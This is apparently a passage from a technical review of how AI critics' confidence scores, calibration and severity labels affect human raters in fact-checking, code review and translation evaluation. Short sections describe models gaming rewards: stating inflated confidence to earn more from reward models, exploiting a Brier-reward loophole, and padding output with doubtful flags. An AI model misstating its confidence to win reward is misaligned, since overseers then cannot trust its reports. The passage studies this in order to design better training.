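In the ten-group experiment, when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than raters with no help (p = .042), while raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. At first sight, this seems to show that adding a confidence score to a verdict is harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when something else, such as a score, accompanies it.

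But both comparisons are with the group that had no help. The effect of the score is the difference between the verdict-only group and the verdict-and-score group, which hardly differ. On the log-odds scale of the regression, the verdict with the score lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 0.356. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for the verdict alone, but it places that drop between 0.172 and 0.343.

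The score therefore added between 0.013 and 0.184 to the drop. The standard error of the 0.356 figure is 0.176, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups should be about as large, because the groups were similar in size. Even a difference of 0.184 is only about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. One result's p-value was just below the conventional 5% cutoff, and the other's may have been just above it.

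The other direct comparison went the opposite way. The full output lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 0.768 without the score and by 0.636 with it. This difference could also be due to chance. Together, the two comparisons give no clear sign that the score increased or reduced over-reliance.

Another reason for caution is that the experiment compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, so a p-value of .042 for one of them isn't strong evidence. The overall benefit of the evidence display (p = .023) deserves similar caution. The harm from the full output is much better supported (p < .001 for both versions).

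Over-reliance can occur without a score. In one of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. The researchers hid the model's confidence because they expected it to encourage deference. Majority votes with this help were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for votes without help. The groups weren't randomly assigned, but the gap is large.

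The DeepMind experiment suggests that a low confidence score gives raters little protection against the AI's mistakes. A verdict with 55% confidence is barely better than a coin toss, so a rater who took the score seriously would mostly ignore the verdict. Yet raters who saw such scores did worse on the AI's mistakes than raters who saw nothing from the AI. The full output may have made the mistakes harder to resist. The team displayed the run that a separate model rated best among those that agreed with the majority verdict. If 18 of 33 runs returned "accurate" for a sentence, the rater saw a polished argument for "accurate", and only the low score reflected the other 15 runs.

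The scores also gave raters little help in choosing between sentences. They ranged only from 50% to 75% in this experiment, and from 50% to 62% on the sentences in the main analysis. Sampling noise was about 8 points, so much of the variation within the narrower range means little.

Because the scores stopped at 75%, the experiment can't show what happens when raters see "high (95%)" beside a wrong verdict, which is probably the more dangerous case. Raters in a later wave did see scores across the full range, but Jain and colleagues report significance tests for the displays only on sentences with low or middling confidence.

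### More practised raters

That later wave repeated four of the conditions on all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 people in each. Many had taken part before, and some had done similar fact-checking for other teams. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters without help were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%.

AI help no longer improved the raters' work, and the evidence display made no significant difference. Raters who saw the full output with the confidence score were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those with no help (p = .004). The next table shows total accuracy after routing, using majority votes on the doubtful sentences.

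| What the later raters saw | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Full output without confidence | 89.3% |
| Full output with confidence | 88.9% |

All four totals are above the AI's 87.7%, so routing still helped. But showing raters everything the AI produced, the standard form of assistance, lost about half of the benefit.

It makes sense that the same display would harm better raters more. On the doubtful sentences, the AI was right about 60% of the time. Copying its verdicts would have lowered the earlier raters' accuracy by about 7 points and the later raters' by about 14. Better raters also need less help when the AI is right and have more correct answers to lose when it is wrong.

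Like the earlier results, these don't establish that showing the score makes the output more harmful. The full output did statistically significant harm with the score but not without it. However, the regression coefficient was −0.317 with the score and no lower than −0.208 without it, and that gap is again only about one standard error. The later wave does strengthen the case that low scores don't protect raters. Scores this time ranged from 50% to 100%, so a low one stood out as a warning, but raters still did worse on the low-scoring sentences than they would have done alone.

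Practice is the obvious explanation for the raters' improvement, but the study didn't isolate its effect. Months of other work, repeat participation and changes in who chose to take part could all have contributed. Whatever the cause, a team that tests a display on new raters can't assume it will still help them a few months later. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the routing cutoff and the type of help.

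### Assigning work and informing raters

A confidence score used for routing only has to pick out a group of cases on which people do better than the AI, and nobody has to interpret it. The developer can check this in advance on a sample of cases that experts have already judged, and can move the cutoff if it is wrong. A score displayed to raters, by contrast, works only if each rater combines it sensibly with their own evidence in each case, and the earlier experiments found that people often don't.

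Routing also gives raters much of the information in the score. Once they know that every item in the queue is doubtful, the difference between 54% and 61% adds almost nothing. Agarwal's fact-checkers likewise gained almost nothing from seeing the exact probability after routing.

A displayed score might be more useful to raters who can choose what to check. In the earlier example of 100 flags, a good label helped only because the rater could skip some of them. Raters in the DeepMind study had to judge every sentence they received, so a score couldn't reduce the number of checks. The score seems to have slowed them down slightly, especially when shown beside the AI's reasoning.

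A score can also be used without routing or display. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses a statistical model to combine human and machine judgments, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It reports that people's input improved the combined judgments on two tasks, even though the machines outperformed the people. People can make their judgments before seeing any AI output, which matters because assistance tends to make them repeat the AI's mistakes.

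For a critic's flags, the DeepMind results suggest using the score to choose which flags a human reviews, then showing that person evidence to check instead of the critic's conclusion. In the line 14 example, the rater could see the division alongside every place where the program filters its list of customers, without the "85%" confidence score or the "major" severity label. Hiding the conclusion is harder for flags than for facts, because pointing at a line of code already suggests that something is wrong with it. The queue would also need to include some unflagged lines, so that raters couldn't assume the critic had flagged every line they were asked about.

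## How an AI critic's confidence is measured and trained

The DeepMind fact-checker's confidence came from agreement among 50 runs. Developers can also ask the critic for a numeric confidence score, read the probabilities it assigns to its words, train a separate scorer, or run a second pass to try to refute each flag. These methods measure different things, so they fail in different ways.

### Asking the critic for a number

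The simplest method is to have the critic write "confidence: 85%" next to its flag. This works with any model, including one whose internals the developer can't see. But the model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence in leading models, warns that the number may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

Stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, which also makes it hard to choose a cutoff. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions in one set. With a cutoff of 50 between low and high confidence, the scores of 24 out of 33 models failed the paper's validity check, because almost no answer counted as doubtful. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 passed. A developer who wants to hide a critic's doubtful flags should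 therefore use data to find the cutoff instead of assuming that 50 separates doubtful flags from confident ones.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer can ask it whether a flag is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

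If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries and to score each critique on whether it was valid and helpful. Raters who saw up to eight critiques of each summary, sorted by score and with the scores displayed, found about 50% more flaws than raters without help. The unassisted raters saw neither critiques nor scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores contributed.

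Token probabilities become less useful when a model reasons at length before its verdict. By the time it writes "Yes", the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for the inflated token probabilities they measured. Reinforcement learning seems to make the problem worse, since *Know When You're Wrong* found miscalibration in open models, especially those trained this way.

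### Training a separate scorer

A developer with enough checked flags can train another model to predict whether a flag is real. This scorer can be a full language model that reads the flag and the code, or a linear probe, which takes less compute. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the critic's network and converts it to a probability. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's probabilities almost matched the actual success rates and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) applies probes to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers.

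Scorers can fail on work unlike their training examples, as Damani and colleagues' results below show. They also learn only what their labels measure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network trained to predict whether a mathematical solution would end in the right answer. Its estimate fell when a contradiction appeared, but not at the earlier step containing the error. A scorer trained only on whether whole programs work could likewise miss the faulty line, so scoring flags well requires training on verdicts about individual flags.

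### Trying to refute the flag

A second pass could check the warning about line 14 by searching the program for a filter that removes customers without orders. This pass produces a verdict, which the developer can turn into a probability by finding what share of the flags it keeps are confirmed by experts.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared several such checks on 848 possible vulnerabilities in add-on code for AI agents.

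| Check | Surviving flags that were real | Real flaws that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 41.9% | 99.7% |
| AI judge that read the nearby lines | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| AI judge that read the whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

A flag that passed the last check warranted about 67% confidence, but the check had discarded more than a third of the real flaws. The researchers decided to review every case by hand.

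A second pass can also be confidently wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction file for coding agents referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer caught the mistake, but an AI reviewer praised the file for its correct folder structure. If that AI reviewer had been used as a second pass, it would probably have dismissed a true flag.

Running the code is a more reliable check than reading it again. For line 14, the second pass could create a customer with no orders and see whether the program crashes. A crash on an input that real users could supply confirms the flag. The absence of a crash is weaker evidence against the flag, since the second pass may have tried the wrong input.

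### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A critic may be right that a piece of work is flawed but wrong about where the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues studied this gap by having their models choose between two answers to the same question. One test based the choice on the model's score for whether an answer had any flaw, while the other used people's judgments of how valid and severe the model's written critiques were.

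Selecting summaries by flaw score gave better results than selecting them by critique, and the gap did not appear to narrow in larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. The gap also appeared on a logic task but was reversed on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the gap may not reflect knowledge of flaws, since a model could, for example, recognise a careless writer's style and predict mistakes without having found any.

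These were 2022 models, but the gap is still a reason to score each flag, including its explanation, rather than the work as a whole.

### Deciding which flags are real

Whatever the method, checking calibration requires a fairly large set of flags with known verdicts. Each score band needs its own sample. If 80% of the flags in a band are real, a sample of 250 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

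Researchers can get verdicts by inserting flaws on purpose. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries and describe the flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. This method gives a verdict only on flags that match the planted flaw. Other flags might also point to real flaws, so the researchers had to ask the person who wrote the summary to judge those. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models produce by accident.

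Executed tests are more objective, but they have to check whether the flagged flaw is real. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) had AI critics give debugging hints on failed solutions to programming-contest problems, then compared each critic's confidence with whether the next attempt passed. When GPT-5 wrote the code and DeepSeek-R1 criticised it, 41 of roughly 425 retries on 200 problems passed, or about 10%. At that pass rate, a critic that named a real bug every time with 90% confidence would look overconfident by about 80 percentage points, because a retry can still fail if the program contains another bug or GPT-5 botches the repair.

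Experts can judge flags directly, but they disagree. In the study of agent add-ons, two researchers agreed on 81.8% of the 159 possible vulnerabilities they both labelled. Marking errors in translations is even harder. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between different rounds of human marking was at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks. If experts split evenly on whether a flag is real, 50% may be the best possible confidence score, however capable the critic is.

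Whether a nitpick counts as a real flaw depends on how "real" is defined. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten leading models to find bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, then compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. AI judges, which had to try to trigger each bug, and a human grader considered about 85% of the findings valid. But at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that the maintainers fixed.

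A confidence of 85% on every flag would therefore be calibrated if "real" means a valid bug, but more than 75 points too high if it means a bug the maintainers fixed in that period. The maintainers hadn't necessarily rejected the other bugs, since they may not have known about them or had time for them. But Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least ten years. A bug's importance therefore belongs in a separate label, not in the confidence score.

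The same ambiguity affects tests of AI code reviewers. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), between 7% and 38% of most systems' comments matched comments in a reference set. A comment that doesn't match counts as a false positive, even though it may be correct.

### Calibration of current judges and critics

Most published measurements are of a model's confidence in its verdicts on whole answers. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, and asked which was better.

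| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

The weaker judges' error stayed high when confidence came from other sources. For GPT-4o, it was 0.47 with agreement among ten samples and 0.45 with token probabilities. However, guessing between two answers should give 50% accuracy, so Mistral-Nemo's 20% suggests that a judge had to make more than one right choice to be scored as correct, perhaps by choosing the same answer again after the two swapped places. If so, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from comparing confidence in one choice with accuracy on a harder test.

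These judges are now old, and *ConfidenceBench* tested newer models on multiple-choice questions. Two models had better-calibrated confidence overall than the human tester, as measured by the Brier score (explained below). Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned more, but newer models weren't always better.

Evidence on narrower judgments is thin. In *Learning From Developers* (2026), a model verified other models' reasoning about changes to the Linux operating system. Its confidence averaged 93 when it was right and 80 when it was wrong, so a rater who saw the score beside a typical mistake would probably have believed the mistake. Keeping only judgments with confidence above 90 still brought a lightweight model close to human performance, although the test had just 80 judgments.

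Paina and colleagues measured agreement on individual flags by running the same model repeatedly. Only 57% of one run's findings appeared in another run. The share of findings that matched a maintainer's fix rose from about 7% to 10.5% for those that appeared in all ten runs. Repetition is therefore weak evidence that a bug matters to maintainers. Agreement between different models may add less evidence than it seems to, because the models tend to flag the same things and so are not independent. When all nine runs of one model found a bug, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none of the nine did.

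### Fitting a recalibration map

A developer who knows that a critic's scores are off can correct them with a recalibration map, a formula that turns each raw score into a new one. In Platt scaling, a common choice, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The developer takes flags with known verdicts and finds the $a$ and $b$ that make those verdicts most probable. Changing $b$ moves all the scores up or down, and changing $a$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them.

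The overconfident critic described earlier displayed 90% on 38 flags, 24 of them real, and 55% on 62 flags, six of them real. The best fit is $a \approx 1.39$ and $b \approx -2.51$, which changes 90% to 63% and 55% to 10%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that fixes $b$ at zero and adjusts only $a$, couldn't lower 55% to 10% because it never moves a score across 50%.

If the share of real flags later falls to 5%, as in the earlier example, the map will still display 63% when the correct figure is 17%. Lowering $b$ by about 2.1 would fix this if nothing else had changed, but in practice other things usually change too. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested recalibration of AI judges across eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to code, by fitting each map on one task and applying it to another. A correction for changed success rates, estimated without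 new labels, made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases.

Platt maps from another task made the score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling did so in 13%, or in only 9% when it was fitted with 16 labelled answers from the new task. A few labels from the new task were thus more useful than a more flexible map from another task. These figures come from small open models and test sets of 24 answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading model tested, Platt maps from other tasks also made scores worse on average, while maps fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved them.

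Recalibrating scores can worsen the decisions of a system that uses a fixed cutoff. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt maps fitted on several other tasks, many scores fell below the 50% cutoff. The system accepted 37% of answers, down from 74%, and the penalty for its decisions, by the researchers' own measure, rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A developer who changes the scores also has to revisit the cutoff.

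Even a well-fitted map is limited because it treats all flags with the same score alike. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours, a pattern no map could reveal. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that a single Platt map has proved ineffective for program repair, and proposes local maps and scores for smaller pieces of code instead.

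### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Another approach is to train the model to report better numbers in the first place. This requires a penalty that is smallest when the model reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score is such a penalty. If the critic reports confidence $q$, it loses $(1-q)^2$ when the flag is real and $q^2$ when it is false. For a flag with probability $p$ of being real, the expected loss is

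$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$, so the critic minimizes its expected loss by reporting $p$. If a flag is 60% likely to be real, reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24. Reporting 0.95 adds $0.35^2$, which raises the expected loss to 0.3625.

Penalties that reward honest probabilities are called proper scoring rules, and not every sensible-looking penalty is one. Suppose the critic's penalty is the distance between its confidence $q$ and the truth, which is $1-q$ for a real flag and $q$ for a false one. On the same flag, which has a 60% chance of being real, the critic's expected penalty is 0.48 if it reports 60% but 0.40 if it claims certainty.

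The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Of the four critics at the start that scored the same 100 flags, the one that gave every flag 30% has an average loss of 0.21. The one that gave scores of 63% and 10% has a loss of 0.14, although both are calibrated. The critic that gave scores of 95% and 85% separated the flags perfectly, but its scores were too high, and its loss is 0.51.

### Training a model with a Brier reward

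Using the Brier score alone as a reward would create a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report zero confidence and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues closed it by adding a point for a correct answer:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right then expects a reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, would not work here. It punishes doubt so heavily that a surely wrong answer would earn more than one with an even chance of being right.

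The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares sources of confidence on these questions and on six other question sets. The middle three rows are for answers from the model with ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness.

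| Source of confidence | ECE, same task | AUROC, same task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate language model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after Brier training | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

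Accuracy was only slightly lower with the Brier reward (62.1%) than without it (63.0%). The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward accounted for most of the reduction in error. Without the analysis, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The advantage was smaller in mathematics. The Brier-trained model and the separate scorer both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, but the separate scorer was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

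These results come from question answering, where the model had to give one answer per question. A critic decides how many flags to raise. Under the same reward, a flag with a 5% chance of being real still earns $0.05^2$, or 0.0025 points, on average, so the critic could keep increasing its reward by adding doubtful flags. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each flag would stop this. With a penalty of 0.09, only flags more than 30% likely to be real would increase the expected reward. If the verdicts used in training come from raters who accept false alarms, the critic also learns to predict what raters accept rather than which flags are real.

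### Reward models that favour high confidence

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which learns from human choices to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence affects the rewards these models give. They added a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy of a response and between 0 and 3 to another, and included an explanation of the scale in the reward model's input. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was one that people had rejected. A language model trained on such rewards can therefore increase its reward by stating higher confidence without improving its answer. Language models did state higher confidence after RLHF than before.

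Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on responses that people chose and to low confidence on those they rejected. On school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained this way had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower, and accuracy 2.7 points higher, than one trained with ordinary RLHF. But people may reject a correct response because it is dull or badly written, so their preference is only a rough guide to whether high confidence was justified.

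The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If $r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence, the new reward is

$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

High confidence now raises the reward for responses that score above average and lowers it for those that score below. This also reduced calibration error. However, the adjustment is linear in $s$, like the distance penalty that rewarded certainty. The best confidence to report is therefore 100% when the model's expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below. The formula discourages confident bad answers, but it gives a critic no incentive to report 60% on a flag that is 60% likely to be real.

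## Minor and major error labels in translation evaluation

After raters accept that a flaw is real, they must decide how much it should count against the whole work. Machine translation offers unusually detailed evidence on this decision because its raters mark individual errors, label each one minor or major, and often also score the whole translation.

### Two ways to turn errors into a score

In the older method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error in a short passage (a "segment"), assign it a category such as "mistranslation" or "spelling", and give it a severity. A formula then produces the score:

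$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}.$$

A segment with one major error (−5) and two minor errors (−1 each) scores −7. Changing a label from minor to major therefore multiplies the deduction for the same flaw by five. WMT (2025), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, deducts only 0.1 points for minor punctuation errors and treats critical errors as major.

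In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method. Raters skip the categories and mark each error as minor (the style, grammar or choice of words could be better) or major (the meaning has seriously changed, or the text is hard to read or less usable). Then, with the marks still on the screen, they score the segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most, and 100 as perfect. The rater's number is the official score and is not calculated from the labels.

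One reason for this design is that the MQM formula penalizes long texts. Repeating a segment and its translation once doubles the penalty, although the quality is the same. A single mistake can also need two marks, as when a wrong German verb requires a different auxiliary verb, which is then also wrong. By 2025 the conference was using error span annotation for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

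Because raters supply both labels and a score, Kocmi and colleagues could estimate how the two relate. They tried different weights for major errors and found that the formula matched raters' scores best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. The number of major errors also correlated more strongly with the scores (−0.52) than the number of minor errors did (−0.20).

The training may have produced the 4.8, which weakens its support for the traditional 5. All raters first completed a tutorial on translating a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside". Its instructions were to mark "walked" as a minor error and score the translation 80%, and to mark "stayed inside" as a major error and score it 20%. The major error therefore took off four times as many points as the minor one. The 4.8 is also only a ratio, so it doesn't give the number of points raters take off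 for either kind of error.

### When an AI marks the errors first

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested what happens when raters start from an AI's flags. A critic based on GPT-4 marked errors in English-to-German translations and labelled each one minor or major. The raters, 21 professional translators, could delete flags, change their labels or add errors. They then scored each segment, with no score suggested by the AI. They worked on 13 versions of the same 207 segments, including one human translation. The comparison group was the first group of unassisted raters from the earlier study by Kocmi and colleagues.

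| | Raters alone | Raters with AI flags | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Share labelled major | 37% | 46% | 45% |
| Penalty under the formula (calculated) | 1.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Raters' mean score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |

The penalties in the table are a calculation from the published averages. For the two groups of raters, they are

$$0.45 \times (0.63 \times 1 + 0.37 \times 5) \approx 1.1, \qquad 1.63 \times (0.54 \times 1 + 0.46 \times 5) \approx 4.6.$$

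The penalty rises about fourfold, while the raters' own scores fall by 5.1 points, which widens their distance from a perfect 100 by 28%, from 18.2 to 23.3 points. Most of the rise in the penalty comes from an increase in the number of errors. If the share of major errors had stayed at 37%, the penalty would still have reached about 4.0.

This suggests that raters don't take off a fixed number of points for each label. The AI-assisted group marked about 0.6 more major errors and 0.6 more minor errors per segment, which would have lowered scores by about 60 points at the tutorial's rates. Unassisted raters may have noticed many of the same flaws and lowered their scores without marking them. Raters with AI help may also have left trivial or doubtful flags in place, since deleting them takes effort, and then ignored them when scoring.

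The calculation can't show how much a "major" label lowers a score, because the AI changed the number of errors, their locations and their labels all at once. The two groups also consisted of different people, which matters a great deal. A second unassisted group of ten translators marked 1.00 errors per segment, for a penalty of 2.2, and gave a mean score of 84.5. Their penalty was double that of the first unassisted group, yet their mean score was higher. To isolate the label's effect, an experiment would have to show the same flaw as minor to some raters and as major to others. None of the translation studies described here did that.

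*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison without AI flags. Three groups of people evaluated English-to-Russian translations from the same eight sources. The penalties and mean scores below were again calculated from published averages.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Penalty | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
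| The conference's own raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 1.5 | 86.7 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 10.1 | 70.9 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 11.3 | 78.3 |

The professional translators marked the most errors but gave higher scores than the in-house evaluators. The translators' score was the average of separate ratings for accuracy and fluency, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, the results fit the idea that raters' overall impressions depend only loosely on how many errors they mark.

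If a system computes an overall score from a critic's severity labels, inflated labels directly affect that score. Raters who choose their own score may correct for some of the inflation, but they may also give serious flaws too little weight.

### How often raters changed the labels

Zouhar and colleagues found that raters changed the severity of about 12% of the AI's errors. Of these changes, 60% were from minor to major and 40% from major to minor. Upgrades were more common partly because the AI had labelled more errors minor than major. If the 12% refers to all the AI's flags, raters upgraded about 13% of the minor ones and downgraded about 11% of the major ones.

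These raters did not treat the critic's labels as systematically inflated, but leaving a label alone is weak evidence that it is right. Kocmi and colleagues had MQM raters mark the same translations again two months later. The raters marked an overlapping error 29.3% of the time, and an overlapping error with the same severity 16.9% of the time. When they found the same error again, their label therefore matched their earlier one in only about 58% of cases. Raters this inconsistent would probably have changed more than 12% of the AI's labels if they had judged each flaw afresh. Many borderline flaws probably kept whichever label the AI had given them.

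The "minor" label is less reliable than the "major" label. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, the overlap between people's marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The overlap between AI models' marks and people's was 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors but only 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones. A human rater would therefore often not have raised an AI critic's minor flags, because they are either nitpicks or false alarms.

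### Errors that the AI missed

To check that raters were paying attention, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI's flags never covered the damage. Each rater also saw the undamaged version.

| | Raters alone | Raters with AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |
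| Errors marked in the damaged version | 1.86 | 4.48 |
| Mean score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Raters with AI help marked the damage more often, so the AI's flags didn't stop them from reading the rest of the text. However, they were less likely to score the damaged version below the intact one. Zouhar and colleagues combine the two measures into overall pass rates, which are similar (65% without AI and 69% with it) and don't show that one measure improved while the other worsened.

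The results also help explain why scores fell so little when the AI added errors. Unassisted raters often gave the damaged version a lower score without marking the damage, which shows that they take off points for flaws they don't mark. Both groups also gave damaged translations the same average score, although one group's screens showed more than twice as many errors.

After one of these misses, raters trusted the AI's other flags less. They accepted 84% of its flags in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues call this a slight decrease in trust, but the share of rejected flags rose from 16% to 27%. The raters' response is also questionable, because a miss is a reason to read unflagged text more carefully but much less reason to doubt the errors the AI does flag. The raters in Dhuliawala's betting game lost trust in a similar way,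 though after wrong answers rather than omissions.

Zouhar and colleagues also argue that the AI misses few errors, because raters added none to 88% of the segments where it found none. They estimate that skipping these segments could save up to 24% of the cost while changing the relative ranking of only one pair of translation systems. But raters left obvious damage unmarked 29% of the time, so a segment they left unmarked may still contain errors.

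*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, gives more reason for doubt. Professional translators who regularly mark translation errors reviewed errors marked by people or by two AI systems, including the same GPT-4 critic. Working from scratch, these raters had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. When they reviewed the AI's marks, they added 174 new errors for every 100 AI ones in Chinese-to-English translation, and 202 for every 100 in English-to-German. If the AI marks no errors in a translation, that may mean little more than that it found no obvious ones.

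Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would notice made-up errors. In one document per language pair, they marked random words that no human rater had flagged and labelled them all "major". Raters left 12.8% of these fake errors unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German. A few raters account for much of the total, including one who kept 78.8%, while the median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively. The fake errors were mixed in with many genuine ones, which may have made them more believable. Because all of them were labelled "major", the test doesn't show whether a "minor" label would have made raters more or less likely to keep them.

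### Agreement and accuracy

When two people scored the same segments, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.376 without the AI's flags and 0.533 with them (1 would mean they ranked the segments in the same order). When the formula was used to calculate scores from the errors they marked, the correlation rose more, from 0.327 without the flags to 0.671 with them. With the flags, raters also agreed more with their own scores from two months earlier.

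Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the shared flags caused the higher agreement on errors. They interpret the higher agreement on scores as a sign of better quality, since people chose those scores themselves. But raters who have just read the same list of errors may agree because they have the same errors in mind, whether or not the list is right.

One result suggests that the AI pulled raters toward GPT-4's translations. The critic, which also ran on GPT-4, and the raters it assisted both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. In an independent set of expert MQM annotations, the human translation came first. Zouhar and colleagues warn of this bias and suggest using two different models to generate the flags.

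Other evidence points towards a real improvement. For individual segments, the AI-assisted scores matched those independent expert annotations somewhat better than the unassisted scores did. Riley and colleagues ran a better test, using as their standard annotations that people had made by revising human-marked errors, with no AI involved. Annotations that started from errors the AI had marked generally agreed with this standard more than annotations made from scratch did. Shared prompting can't explain this gain, because the raters who produced the standard never saw the AI's marks. Most likely, a second look helped raters find errors they would otherwise have missed. Raters who revised other people's marks benefited in the same way.

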